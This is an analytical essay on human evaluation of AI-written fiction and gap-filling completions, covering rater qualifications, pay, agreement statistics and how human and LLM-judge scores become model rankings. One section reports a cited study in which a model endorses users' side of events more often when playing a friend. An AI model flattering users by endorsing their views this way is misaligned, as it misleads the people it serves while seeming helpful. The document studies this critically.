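Feng and colleagues describe the raters' education but don't report whether any of them has published a story, edited a magazine or taught composition. They also don't break down the 29 raters by subject, so the panel could include twenty literature students or only two. The breakdown matters because a psychology degree teaches people to write up experiments, which does little to prepare them to judge a missing scene in a short story.

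Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, set a much higher standard by hiring 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Some of these writers have since won Stegner Fellowships, become editors at literary magazines or signed contracts with publishers such as W. W. Norton. For comparison, they also recruited 516 "general readers", all with a college degree. A degree is the only qualification that all 36 gap-filling raters share, so some of them might count as general readers by this definition.

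That is a little harsh, because a doctoral student of literature reads far more closely than most graduates do. The engineers may be useful too, because the commentary on innovation discusses machine bearings and core technologies, and an engineer might notice an impossible claim that a novelist would miss. Since one false fact is enough to fail a completion, it makes sense to have some technical readers if they get the technical passages. Feng and colleagues don't describe matching raters to passages in this way.

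The three experts who checked the benchmark's material for Feng and colleagues have an even looser connection to literature. They have master's degrees in humanities, journalism and finance, and each has two years' experience in the LLM industry. They checked the genre labels, revised the instructions, and probably also decided when a model's text was better than a published author's. Their industry experience might help them recognise the typical features of model prose, or it might have made them used to it.

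Testing raters' ability could be more informative than checking their degrees. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed people to decide whether long research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. They tested four professional teams on the reports and five on the coding records, then hired the most accurate team for each. Both teams scored above 90%. A group within the project then labelled the same material separately, and the researchers settled each disagreement by rechecking the evidence.

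| Accuracy against the final labels | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired teams | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |

The hired annotators needed only an undergraduate education, plus some technical knowledge for the coding work, but they did better than the project's insiders. A similar trial for gap-filling could easily measure how many false facts and contradictions a rater catches. It would be less useful for measuring taste, because there is no answer key for whether a paragraph deserves a 3 or a 4.

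### Ten dollars for nine scores

Feng and colleagues give a price of $10 for "each data", which covers nine scores. This most likely means that a rater received $10 for scoring all nine completions of one item. Two raters scored each of the 221 items, so on that reading the total was $4,420, including $1,340 for the 67 gap-filling items. Each score cost about $1.11, and the average rater earned about $123 over the two months. If the $10 covered both raters or included an agency's fee, the raters earned less.

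Neither paper reports how long a set of nine took, so hourly pay can only be estimated. For an average item, a rater has to read the context and ten versions of the missing passage, which is roughly 6,300 Chinese characters if the completions are about as long as the reference.

| Time per set | Hourly pay | Total hours for the average rater |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $30 | 4 |
| 40 minutes | $15 | 8 |
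| 60 minutes | $10 | 12 |

Twenty minutes is too short for careful work. Adults typically read Chinese at around 250 to 300 characters a minute, so reading everything once takes 21 to 25 minutes. The rater also has to check facts, which adds 27 minutes if each completion contains three worth checking and each search takes a minute. The set then takes about 50 minutes, and the rater earns about $12 an hour. A scene from a novel might contain nothing to look up, so a rater could finish in half an hour and earn $20 an hour.

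Going by the last column of the table, the average rater worked for only about 12 hours over the two months, even at an hour per set, so people could fit this occasional work around their studies.

The other tasks in the study paid less for the time they took. Feng and colleagues mention only one price, but when models wrote whole texts, a set of nine plus the reference ran to between 14,000 and 17,000 characters. At 300 characters a minute, reading the longest sets once takes almost an hour, not counting any checking or rereading. Raters therefore had more reason to rush the whole texts than the gap-filling items.

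A flat price rewards speed on every task, though, and the guideline by Feng and colleagues also encourages it, advising raters to "accelerate the judgment process" by following the scoring logic. The easiest way to save time is to skip the fact-checking. In the 50-minute example, a rater who did this would roughly double their hourly pay, and their scores would look normal unless the other rater found an error. This would benefit confident, well-written completions with a wrong date or place, which the absolute criteria are supposed to fail.

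The final re-check by five of the raters offers some protection against this. But if they shared the work equally, each had 44 items to review, more than three times as many as the average rater had scored. At 50 minutes an item, a proper review would have taken each of them about 37 hours. Feng and colleagues don't report how long the re-check took or whether it was paid, but it seems more likely to have been a quick look for odd scores than a second round of fact-checking.

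### What other projects pay

Many evaluations of generated text use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites earlier research that put average earnings there at $2 to $5 an hour. Only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Some researchers paid much more than that. *TuringAdvice* (2020) required workers to pass an exam before comparing a model's advice with a person's. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) had workers score a set of stories from 1 to 5 on several criteria, with a human-written story hidden among the model-written ones. *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* (Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf, 2023) gave workers a much smaller task, which was to decide whether a word or two made sense in a gap in a sentence. Pan and colleagues, who studied rewritten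 college application essays, used the freelance site Upwork to hire native English speakers who had humanities degrees or taught humanities.

| Study | Who did what | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| *TuringAdvice* | Crowd workers compared advice | At least $15 an hour |
| *Locally Typical Sampling* | Crowd workers scored sets of stories | $2 a set |
| Shani and colleagues | Crowd workers judged very short completions | $0.02 each |
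| Pan and colleagues | Humanities graduates and teachers scored essays | $25 an hour |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Creative writers compared excerpts | $75 for ten comparisons of quality, $100 for ten of style |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | General readers compared excerpts | About $15 an hour |
| Feng and colleagues | Graduates and postgraduates scored completions | $10 for nine |
| Peng and colleagues | Professional teams checked requirements | "Above the local market rate" |

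Readers can't work out hourly pay from a price per item unless researchers also report how long each item takes. Shani and colleagues' payment per completion is the smallest figure in the table, but a worker who judged one completion every five seconds would earn $14.40 an hour, more than a gap-filling rater who took 50 minutes over a set. At ten seconds per completion, the worker would earn $7.20 an hour.

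Peng and colleagues report that their annotation took about 500 hours, which they valued at $24,500 using an American reference rate of $49 an hour for skilled technical annotation. They used the rate only to estimate the cost and don't report what the annotators were paid. By that estimate, each of the 2,458 yes/no answers cost about $10, the same as nine scores in the gap-filling study. But the material was much longer, with coding records averaging 49,400 tokens (words or parts of words).

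Chakrabarty and colleagues' creative writers earned more than Feng and colleagues' gap-filling raters, even per word read. Ten quality comparisons contain up to 9,000 English words, so the writers earned at least $8.30 per thousand words. A gap-filling set is equivalent to roughly 4,000 English words, so its raters earned about $2.50 per thousand. The writers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, but the gap-filling raters had to check facts.

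Comparing pay in dollars across countries can be misleading. Feng and colleagues don't say where their raters live, but if they are students in Beijing, $12 an hour is about three times the city's minimum wage for part-time work. That could be decent pay for them, even though it would be poor pay for an American editor.

Feng and colleagues still describe their raters better than most papers do, giving the number of raters, their education and the price. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers and found that the vast majority left out crucial details about their crowd work.

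Giving raters less to read is a cheaper way to raise their hourly pay. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which tested models' feedback on fiction, used short stories partly because raters could read them efficiently. In gap-filling tasks, the context can't be shortened very much, because a shorter context gives a model fewer chances to contradict it.

### Would higher pay improve the scores?

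The best-known experiment suggests that paying workers more might not make their work more accurate. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied what Mechanical Turk workers earned for putting traffic photographs in order and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks, but not more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel better rewarded than the others.

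How the researchers paid mattered more than how much. Workers found more of the words when they were paid for each finished puzzle than when they were paid for each word. Feng and colleagues apparently also paid only for finished work, since a rater had to give all nine scores to earn the $10. But a rater could enter nine scores without reading anything, while a worker had to find the right words to finish a puzzle.

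The experiment also doesn't show what happens when higher pay attracts different people. A published novelist who can earn $75 for ten comparisons is unlikely to spend an hour on nine completions for $10. Higher pay is probably worthwhile for recruiting better raters, but it won't make careless raters careful.

For raters who are already good enough, an hourly wage would help more than a higher price per set. Raters paid $15 a set instead of $10 still earn more per hour if they skip checking the facts, while raters on an hourly wage lose no pay by checking them. At Pan and colleagues' rate of $25 an hour and 50 minutes a set, scoring all the gap-filling items twice would have cost about $2,800 instead of $1,340. Hourly pay does encourage some people to work slowly, but for this task that does less harm than skipping the fact-checking.

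### What trained readers notice

The most relevant evidence on gap-filling casts doubt on crowd workers' ratings. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper on software that finds missing content in novels, describes a 2019 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers judged text that models had written to fill gaps in stories. One in every eleven questions checked whether the workers were paying attention, and they did little better on these than random guessing. If they were guessing on these questions, their other answers were probably unreliable too.

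Karpinska and colleagues compared crowd workers with English teachers as judges of stories. The teachers could distinguish human stories from model-written ones, but the crowd workers couldn't, even after strict screening. The workers' ratings improved when they saw the model's text next to a human reference. This supports showing raters the reference completion, particularly if some gap-filling raters have little experience of judging prose. The models in that study are very old, and teachers might find stories by current models much harder to identify.

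Expertise matters more for some criteria than for others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2020 study that found crowd workers had great difficulty judging a text's usefulness and repetition but were suitable for judging other qualities. Repetition is one of the faults that can make a gap-filling completion fail, and to find it, a rater must remember the context while reading nine versions of what comes next.

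Using expert raters can also change which system ranks first. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to assess translations that crowd workers had already scored. The translators ranked the systems in a substantially different order and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also marked individual errors, a more detailed method than the crowd workers used, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

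The clearest comparison for literary prose is from Chakrabarty and colleagues. Their writers and three language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human excerpt and a model's without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The team then repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on a single author's complete works.

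| How often readers chose the model's excerpt | Creative writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer in style, ordinary models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary models are converted from the published odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe those results as a six- to eightfold preference for human writing, which makes the gap sound larger than it was. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the model by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the preference. The writers chose the human excerpt for quality about 73% of the time, a little under three times as often as the model's.

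Most writers preferred the human excerpts, while most general readers preferred the models'. In gap-filling, the same difference in taste could lead a writer to give a flawless completion a 3 and a general reader to give it a 5.

The writers seem to have reacted to real features of the text, since they chose an excerpt less often the more strongly detection software identified it as machine-written. Clichés explained part of this effect, which was much weaker among general readers. But the 28 writers who judged the excerpts had also written the human ones. None judged their own work, though they may have favoured the kind of prose that creative writing programmes teach. Loyalty to human authors can't fully explain their choices, since they preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to their colleagues'.

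Those models date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how current ones would do. The gap between the two groups of readers shrank with the better models but didn't disappear.

### Are ordinary readers the better judges?

Most people who ask a model to finish a speech or a story are writing for ordinary readers, not graduates of programs like the Iowa Writers' Workshop. If those readers enjoy a paragraph that a novelist would call clichéd, it is hard to see why the novelist's opinion should decide which model is better. Ordinary readers' preference for model prose also seems to hold in more than one sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written passages.

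Readers can like a text without noticing what is wrong with it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, playing either a friend or a therapist. It was more likely to endorse the person's view of events when playing a friend, for example by agreeing about who was to blame, and more often suggested another way of seeing things when playing a therapist.

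Two people with clinical training and 94 American adults without it looked for endorsement in a sample of the replies. The majority of lay raters caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that both experts had identified. They rarely reported endorsement where the experts had found none. Yet they rated all the replies about equally helpful, with averages between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 4 for each role.

The experts themselves agreed fairly poorly on endorsement (a kappa of 0.40), and the 30 instances include only those they agreed on. These were presumably easier to spot, so lay raters may miss a larger share of the subtle cases. With only 30 instances, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

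Chi and colleagues conclude that measuring how helpful a reply feels is different from measuring what it actually does. The same is true of gap-filling, so lay readers' enjoyment is not a reason to let them apply the absolute criteria. The best raters for those criteria are the people who catch the most errors, regardless of their degree.

For scores from 3 to 5, the argument for using ordinary readers as raters is much stronger, at least if the aim is to please them. Feng and colleagues instead want to compare models with professional human writers, which justifies using expert judges. But those judges need to know professional writing well, and the raters' reported qualifications don't show that they do.

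A better design would have two carefully selected raters check each completion for errors, then have a larger group of ordinary readers compare the ones that pass with the reference. A team that also wanted an expert opinion could add a few published writers and report their scores separately. Averaging the readers' and writers' scores would hide the disagreement that Chakrabarty and colleagues found.

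Hiring general readers instead of writers wouldn't necessarily save money. Writers agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08). If these figures are treated as reliabilities, by the Spearman–Brown formula it would take about eight general readers to match one writer's consistency. At six minutes a comparison and $15 an hour, eight readers cost $12, while a writer costs $7.50. Using eight readers would give a steadier measure of popular taste, but it wouldn't make them share the writer's opinions.

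### Raters who ask a chatbot

Any of these raters could also have an LLM do the grading. A tired rater can paste the context, the reference and nine completions into a chatbot and have nine scores within a minute. At $10 a set, that would pay about $600 an hour.

Crowd workers were already using LLMs in 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used one to summarise medical abstracts. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate at about 30% among workers who were given no instructions about LLM use. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that rate. These figures are for writing summaries, and the rate for scoring may differ. But chatbots are now much better and far more widely used, and a list of nine scores has no wording that could reveal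 LLM use.

Disabling copy and paste would be awkward in the gap-filling study, because its guideline recommends copying the passage into a separate web page to read it. The guideline's working tips don't mention LLMs. Peng and colleagues told their annotators not to consult "any LLM-judge prediction". This rules out copying a model's verdict, but arguably still allows annotators to ask a chatbot to find the relevant part of a long document.

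If gap-filling raters did use chatbots, the damage would be hard to detect. Two raters who consulted the same model would agree closely and so look reliable. An LLM judge's scores would also appear to match human opinion when they were partly matching another LLM's.

The raters agreed poorly with the GPT and GLM judges on whole texts, which is weak evidence against widespread copying from those models. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the raters most. Some raters may have used DeepSeek, but we would also see this result if DeepSeek were the best judge.

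Scores that raters secretly copy from an LLM are useless for checking an LLM judge, and a team that wants a model's scores can get them directly for much less than $10 a set. The copied scores might still be more accurate than a careless rater's own. In Chi and colleagues' study, two LLM judges matched the experts on endorsement better than the average of the lay raters did.

A complete ban on AI is unrealistic, because raters have to look up facts and search engines often put an AI-written answer above the results. A workable rule would let raters use a chatbot to find a source, but require them to open the source themselves and forbid them to ask the chatbot for a score. The scoring page could also record how long each set takes. These times would identify raters who haven't read the text, such as those who finish 6,300 characters in five minutes, and would show what honest raters earn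 per hour.

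## How far raters agree, and how scores become a ranking

Two raters scored every completion in the gap-filling study, and Feng and colleagues cite the two raters' agreement as evidence of "high consistency". But there are several ways to measure agreement, and they can give quite different numbers for the same scores.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters score the same 50 completions and give only scores of 2, 3 and 4. This invented table shows how many completions got each pair of scores.

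| | Rater 2 gave 2 | Rater 2 gave 3 | Rater 2 gave 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gave 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Rater 1 gave 3 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 22 |
| Rater 1 gave 4 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 11 | 22 | 17 | 50 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of completions to which both raters gave the same score. Here it is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two raters scoring at random would still sometimes match.

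*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. Rater 1 gave a 2 to 20% of the completions and rater 2 gave a 2 to 22%, so if their scores were unrelated, both would give a 2 to about 4.4% of them. The same calculation gives 19.4% for matching 3s and 12.2% for matching 4s, which makes 36% in all. The formula, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out in a guide to agreement statistics, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

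With these numbers, kappa is (0.72 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses, usually by squaring the difference between the two scores. In the table, 14 completions differ by one point and none by two, so the average squared difference is 0.28. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the expected average would be 1.08. The quadratic-weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.28/1.08, or 0.74. Weighting by the unsquared difference would give 0.64.

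Partial credit makes sense for disagreements among scores from 3 to 5, which are degrees of quality. It makes less sense between 2 and 3, because under the gap-filling guideline a 2 means the rater found a fault and a 3 means they found none. Five of the 14 disagreements in the table are between a 2 and a 3, and under the weighting they get the same partial credit as a disagreement between a 3 and a 4.

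*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits data like the German student answers, where some answers had more raters than others. For the invented table, alpha is 0.57 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.74 if each is weighted by the squared difference between the scores, almost the same as the two kappas.

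*Pearson correlation* measures how closely one rater's scores rise and fall with the other's. It is also 0.74 here, but it doesn't reflect differences in how strict the raters are. If rater 2 had given every completion one point less than rater 1, the correlation would be 1, percent agreement would be zero and plain kappa would be −0.33. James therefore advises against treating a correlation as a measure of reliability in the strict sense.

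The kappa of 0.56 is also very uncertain because it is based on only fifty completions. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.76. James recommends publishing such intervals, but neither Tsinghua paper gives one for its agreement figures.

The number of possible scores also affects agreement. In Davide and Collovà (2026), *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two annotators checked whether a model had returned to the correct answer after the researchers altered its internal workings. Their kappa was 0.68 for a yes/no judgement and 0.54 on a five-level scale. A five-point scale therefore shouldn't be expected to match the kappa of 0.82 for the yes/no checklists on Brazilian exam answers.

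### The reported figures

Feng and colleagues report agreement in four places:

| Source | Texts scored | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HoWToBench*, main text | 221 items from all three tasks | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| *HoWToBench*, appendix | Whole texts only, from three models | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| *HoWToBench*, English trial | 17 items, nine models | 0.72 (statistic not named) | |
| *RAVEL* | 200 items from four tasks | 0.71 | 0.87 |

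The last row repeats the first, so it adds no evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. The main figure is acceptable by that rule and the appendix figure isn't, although both come from the same project. James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

Feng and colleagues don't state whether their kappa of 0.71 is weighted. This matters because 0.71 would be a weaker result with quadratic weights than without them. The kappa is probably unweighted, or uses milder weights, because it is well below the correlation of 0.87. A quadratic-weighted kappa is lower than the correlation only if the two sets of scores differ in their average or spread. For a gap this large, one set would have to average about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the other. With 36 people sharing the work, that is unlikely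 unless the team put the stricter rater's scores in the same column each time.

If the agreement statistic is unweighted, and the scores were spread as in the invented table, 0.71 means two raters gave exactly the same score about 81% of the time. The appendix figure of 0.56 would mean about 72%.

There is no separate agreement figure for gap-filling, and its absence from the lower result doesn't show that agreement on it was high. Whole texts made up 1,386 of the 1,989 texts that people scored. If all of them had a kappa of 0.56, gap-filling would need a kappa of about 1.05 to bring the average up to 0.71, and the maximum is 1. Kappas don't average exactly like this, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that 0.56 doesn't describe whole texts in general.

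A likelier explanation is that the appendix uses texts from only GLM-4-plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. These models' average automatic scores range from 5.34 to 5.81 out of 10, compared with 4.59 to 6.10 for the ten models in the main results. When texts are closer in quality, careful raters have fewer real differences to agree on, so both statistics tend to fall. Agreement on gap-filling could be higher or lower than either figure, and Feng and colleagues could calculate it from the scores they already have.

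### The final recheck

In *RAVEL*, the five raters who had agreed most with the others re-checked the scores for the data planned for release. Feng and colleagues don't explain whether these five could change a score on their own, or whether the agreement figures date from before or after the recheck.

The agreement figure of 0.71 could depend heavily on whether Feng and colleagues calculated it before or after a checker revised the scores. If a checker sees a 3 and a 4 for the same completion and changes the 3 to a 4, the scores match only because one person saw both. If agreement was calculated after such changes, 0.71 overstates how often two people independently gave the same score.

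Choosing checkers by their agreement with other raters also favours the majority's taste. Suppose 24 of the 36 raters like ornate prose and 12 like plain prose. Two raters with the same taste give matching scores 80% of the time, and two with different tastes 50% of the time. A rater who likes ornate prose then matches the other 35 about 70% of the time on average, and one who likes plain prose about 59%. The five raters with the highest agreement would almost certainly all prefer ornate prose, even if those who like plain prose were just as careful. The scores that seemed wrong to these five would mostly come from raters who like plain prose.

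James makes a related point about experts, warning that a group with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share.

The recheck probably did more good than harm for the absolute criteria, which depend little on taste. The team should have left scores of 3 to 5 unchanged. It could still release the original scores, which would show how many the five changed and in which direction.

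### When nearly every score is high

Kappa, like alpha in the German student data, can be low simply because raters give almost everything the same score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted and summarised the legal issues in Italian tax-court judgments, and two experts with PhDs in tax law scored the results from 1 to 5. For form (readability, grammar and legal terminology), the experts gave identical scores to 78.6% of the 28 summaries and were within one point on the rest, yet kappa was −0.11, which indicates agreement worse than chance.

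The published averages and agreement rates fit the following table.

| | Expert 2 gave 4 | Expert 2 gave 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gave 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert 1 gave 5 | 2 | 22 |

The first expert gave a 5 to 24 summaries and the second to 26. At those rates, they would agree about 81% of the time by chance, slightly more often than they actually did. Weighting kappa makes no difference, because the experts used only two adjacent scores. On another quality, how well the model reported the outcome of each issue, both experts gave every item a 5. Their agreement was perfect, but kappa was undefined because its formula would require dividing by zero.

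Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.98 for the form of the summaries. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) handles the same problem by reporting the raw percentage agreement alongside the corrected figures.

The negative kappa still gives some information, though. Six summaries lost a point, each from only one of the two experts. The experts clearly agreed that the summaries were good, and AC2 reflects that. But the scores don't show that they agreed on which summaries were slightly worse, and a study that ranks models needs raters who can. Six cases are too few to prove that these experts couldn't.

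This problem will affect gap-filling studies as models improve. If the models of late 2026 earned mostly 4s and 5s, kappa could fall well below 0.71 even with equally careful raters. The best protection is to publish the full table of score pairs, which has only 25 numbers on a five-point scale and lets readers calculate whichever agreement statistic they prefer.

### From two scores to a model's average

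Averaging the two raters' scores for each text makes the result more reliable than either score alone. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to raters in the same way as to criteria. With two raters and the appendix correlation of 0.67, it gives the average a reliability of 1.34/1.67, or about 0.80. If a new pair of raters scored the same texts, their averages should correlate at about 0.80 with the first pair's. A correlation of 0.87 between the two raters would give a reliability of 0.93. With a correlation of 0.67, a reliability of 0.90 requires five raters per text.

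James describes research on "k-rater reliability", which similarly finds that agreement between single raters often understates how stable their average is. But averaging can't remove a mistake that both scores share, such as when a checker changed one to match the other.

The next step is to average each model's scores over all the items, so that unusually high and low scores partly cancel out. Suppose a single completion's score typically differs from the model's long-run average by 0.9 points, because of the item, chance variation in the model's output and rater error. The typical error in the model's average is then 0.9/√67, or 0.11 points, over 67 gap-filling items, and 0.06 points over all 221 items.

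The last step is to sort the nine averages. The table below shows how often two models would end up in the wrong order under these assumptions.

| True difference between two models | Wrong order with 67 items | Wrong order with 221 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 37% | 28% |
| 0.1 points | 26% | 12% |
| 0.3 points | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

The real risk is probably somewhat lower, because every model gets the same items and the same pair of raters for each item, so a hard item or a strict rater lowers all nine scores together. Even so, a difference of 0.05 points on 67 items would be very weak evidence of which model is better.

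### A good ranking from poor scores

The best-known result in *HoWToBench* is a system-level correlation of 0.93 between human scores and those from the team's automatic method, the tree of weighted criteria. Averaging the scores for each system hides most of the disagreement about individual texts, so the correlation doesn't mean that the method nearly always agrees with people about a text.

A simple model shows how. Assume that people and the automatic judge agree perfectly on how good each model is in the long run, but that both make large, unrelated errors on single texts. The expected system-level correlation is then roughly:

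V / (V + E/n)

V is the variance of the models' true averages, E is the variance of everything else that affects a single score, and n is the number of texts per model. Suppose the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 around them. Then V is 0.09 and E is 0.81.

| Texts per model | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
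| 10 | 0.53 |
| 67 | 0.88 |
| 221 | 0.96 |

The judge looks almost useless with one text per model and excellent with 221, although it judges each text no better in the second case.

Feng and colleagues' results seem to contain an example. They name GPT-4o as the judge for the methods they compare, including the one that reached 0.93. But when they correlate judges with people text by text in the appendix, GPT-4o agrees very poorly with the human scores. The two tests aren't identical, since the appendix leaves out gap-filling and uses texts from only three models.

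*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found a similar split between whole systems and single sentences when it compared word-matching scores with human ratings. For systems, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.73, but only the highest was statistically significant. For sentences, all the correlations were significant but fairly low. Significance was much easier to reach for sentences because the study had many sentences and few systems.

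A system-level correlation is therefore a reason to trust a judge's ranking of models, but not its choice between two drafts of the same paragraph. The pairwise test in *RAVEL* is more useful for assessing that choice. The judge scored 88% on only about 50 gap-filling pairs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. That rate would also depend on how many of the pairs were close.

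### Why nine models are so few

However many texts each model writes, a system-level correlation has only one data point per model. The usual way to find its uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to a value z, which behaves more regularly:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

A correlation of 0.93 becomes z = 1.66. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is now the number of models, so it is 0.41 for nine models. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.86 to 2.46, which converts back to correlations from about 0.70 to 0.99. With 50 models, the correlations would range from 0.88 to 0.96.

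This range shows how well the method might rank other models of the same kind. Someone who cares only about these nine models needs to know instead how much their averages could change with another sample of items or raters. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns more generally that a high correlation may come partly from a lucky set of human ratings, and that repeating the experiment could give a different result.

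Piccioli and colleagues tested how much their results varied by recalculating them 10,000 times, each time drawing whole judgments at random from their sample and allowing repeats. Without collecting new human scores, Feng and colleagues could do the same with whole items, keeping all nine texts for an item together, and report how often each model finished first, second and so on.

One unusual model can also raise a correlation a great deal. If eight models are close in quality, their human and automatic scores might each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and be uncorrelated. Adding a ninth model that scores 0.6 points below their average on both measures raises the correlation from 0 to 0.80, although the automatic method can only identify the worst model.

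The *HoWToBench* results may include such a model. On gap-filling, the automatic judges gave Llama 3.3 an average of 4.36, while the next-lowest model had 5.12. But it isn't clear whether Llama was among the nine models whose texts people scored. Feng and colleagues say the nine texts per item came from the models in their main results, though those results cover ten. Their separate list of nine evaluated models leaves out Llama and o3-mini and includes Qwen-plus, which has no scores in the main table.

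Rank correlations are a useful check because they don't depend on how far apart the models' scores are. For the tree method on all tasks, Spearman's rank correlation is also 0.93, so an outlier can't be the main reason for the high figure.

### Which grading methods the scores can separate

The next table shows how the main automatic methods did across all three tasks. The ranges use the calculation above. The last column comes from another rank correlation, Kendall's, which depends on how many of the 36 pairs of models a method orders the same way people do. BLEURT is a small neural network trained to imitate human ratings.

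| Method | Correlation | 95% range | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with planned weights | 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.99 | 33 |
| Tree with a plain average | 0.89 | 0.55 to 0.98 | 29 |
| Detailed rubric, best run | 0.89 | 0.55 to 0.98 | 30 |
| Judge picks its own criteria, best run | 0.88 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 30 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.75 | 0.17 to 0.94 | 28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 | −0.29 to 0.86 | 19 |
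| BLEURT | −0.19 | −0.76 to 0.54 | 16 |

The tree is clearly better than BLEURT, since their ranges don't overlap. But overlapping ranges don't prove that two methods are equally good, because every method scored the same nine models and was compared with the same human scores. Williams's test accounts for this, but it requires the correlation between the two methods' scores, which Feng and colleagues don't report.

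A reasonable guess for the tree with and without planned weights is 0.97, since both versions use the same scores for the separate criteria. The test then gives a p-value of about 0.3, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. For the tree against ROUGE-L, the p-value is near or below 0.05 for most plausible guesses, so the tree is probably better. The p-value for the tree against BLEU-1 falls between these two. BLEU-1 is probably worse than the tree too, but nine models aren't enough to confirm it.

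The claim that planned weights improve the ranking therefore rests on four of the 36 pairs of models. It may well be true, and it fits the argument that different genres need different weights. There is even less evidence that the tree beats a detailed rubric, since they differ by only three pairs.

The evidence is even weaker for gap-filling alone. The tree, the plain average, the detailed rubric, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L all have correlations between 0.84 and 0.87, which are too close to rank with this data. BLEURT, at 0.19, is probably worse than all of them. The judge that picks its own criteria may also be worse, but that gap could be due to chance.

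Feng and colleagues list a cost of $7.34 for the tree and $1.31 for a single run of the detailed rubric. Someone who wants to rank models on gap-filling has little reason to pay more than five times as much for the tree unless they also want its separate scores for each criterion.

Correlations between human ratings and automatic metrics are least informative when models have similar scores, as the models that matter most to developers often do. Research on automatic summaries has found this repeatedly. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that the correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, is near zero among systems with very similar scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found wide uncertainty in such correlations even on established summarisation data.

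In *HoWToBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash has an overall automatic score of 5.43 and DeepSeek-V3 has 5.42. On gap-filling, DeepSeek-V3 leads by 0.01. A scoring method could put these two models in the wrong order and still match the human order on the other 35 pairs of models, so a high correlation with human rankings is no reason to trust either 0.01-point lead.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends having people compare similar systems directly, instead of scoring a wide range of systems separately. For gap-filling, raters would see one completion from each of two similar models and choose the better one. If they preferred the same model 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the preference. Detecting a 55% preference would take nearly 800, more than twice the number of gap-filling items in *HoWToBench*.

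## Biases in raters' scores and what reduces them

If one rater gives a completion a 5 and another gives it a 2, an agreement statistic shows that they disagree but not why. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* says of school tests that agreement figures can't establish how much inaccuracy the scores contain or what type it is. The cause determines what a team should do about the disagreement.

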